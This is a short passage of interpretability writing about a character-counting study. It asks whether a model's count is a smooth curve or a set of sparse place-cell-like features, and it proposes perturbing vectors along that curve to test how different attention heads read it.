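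The character-counting study may contain a real example. Gurnee and colleagues describe the count both as a smooth curve and as a family of sparse features that divide up the curve, which they compare to place cells. But the sparse features come from their method of analysis, so the two descriptions do not show that different parts of the model use the curve differently. Researchers could test for this by shifting a vector slightly along the curve and recording how each head that receives it responds. If one head's output changed smoothly while another's stayed the same until the vector crossed a boundary, the two heads would be using one curve in two formats.
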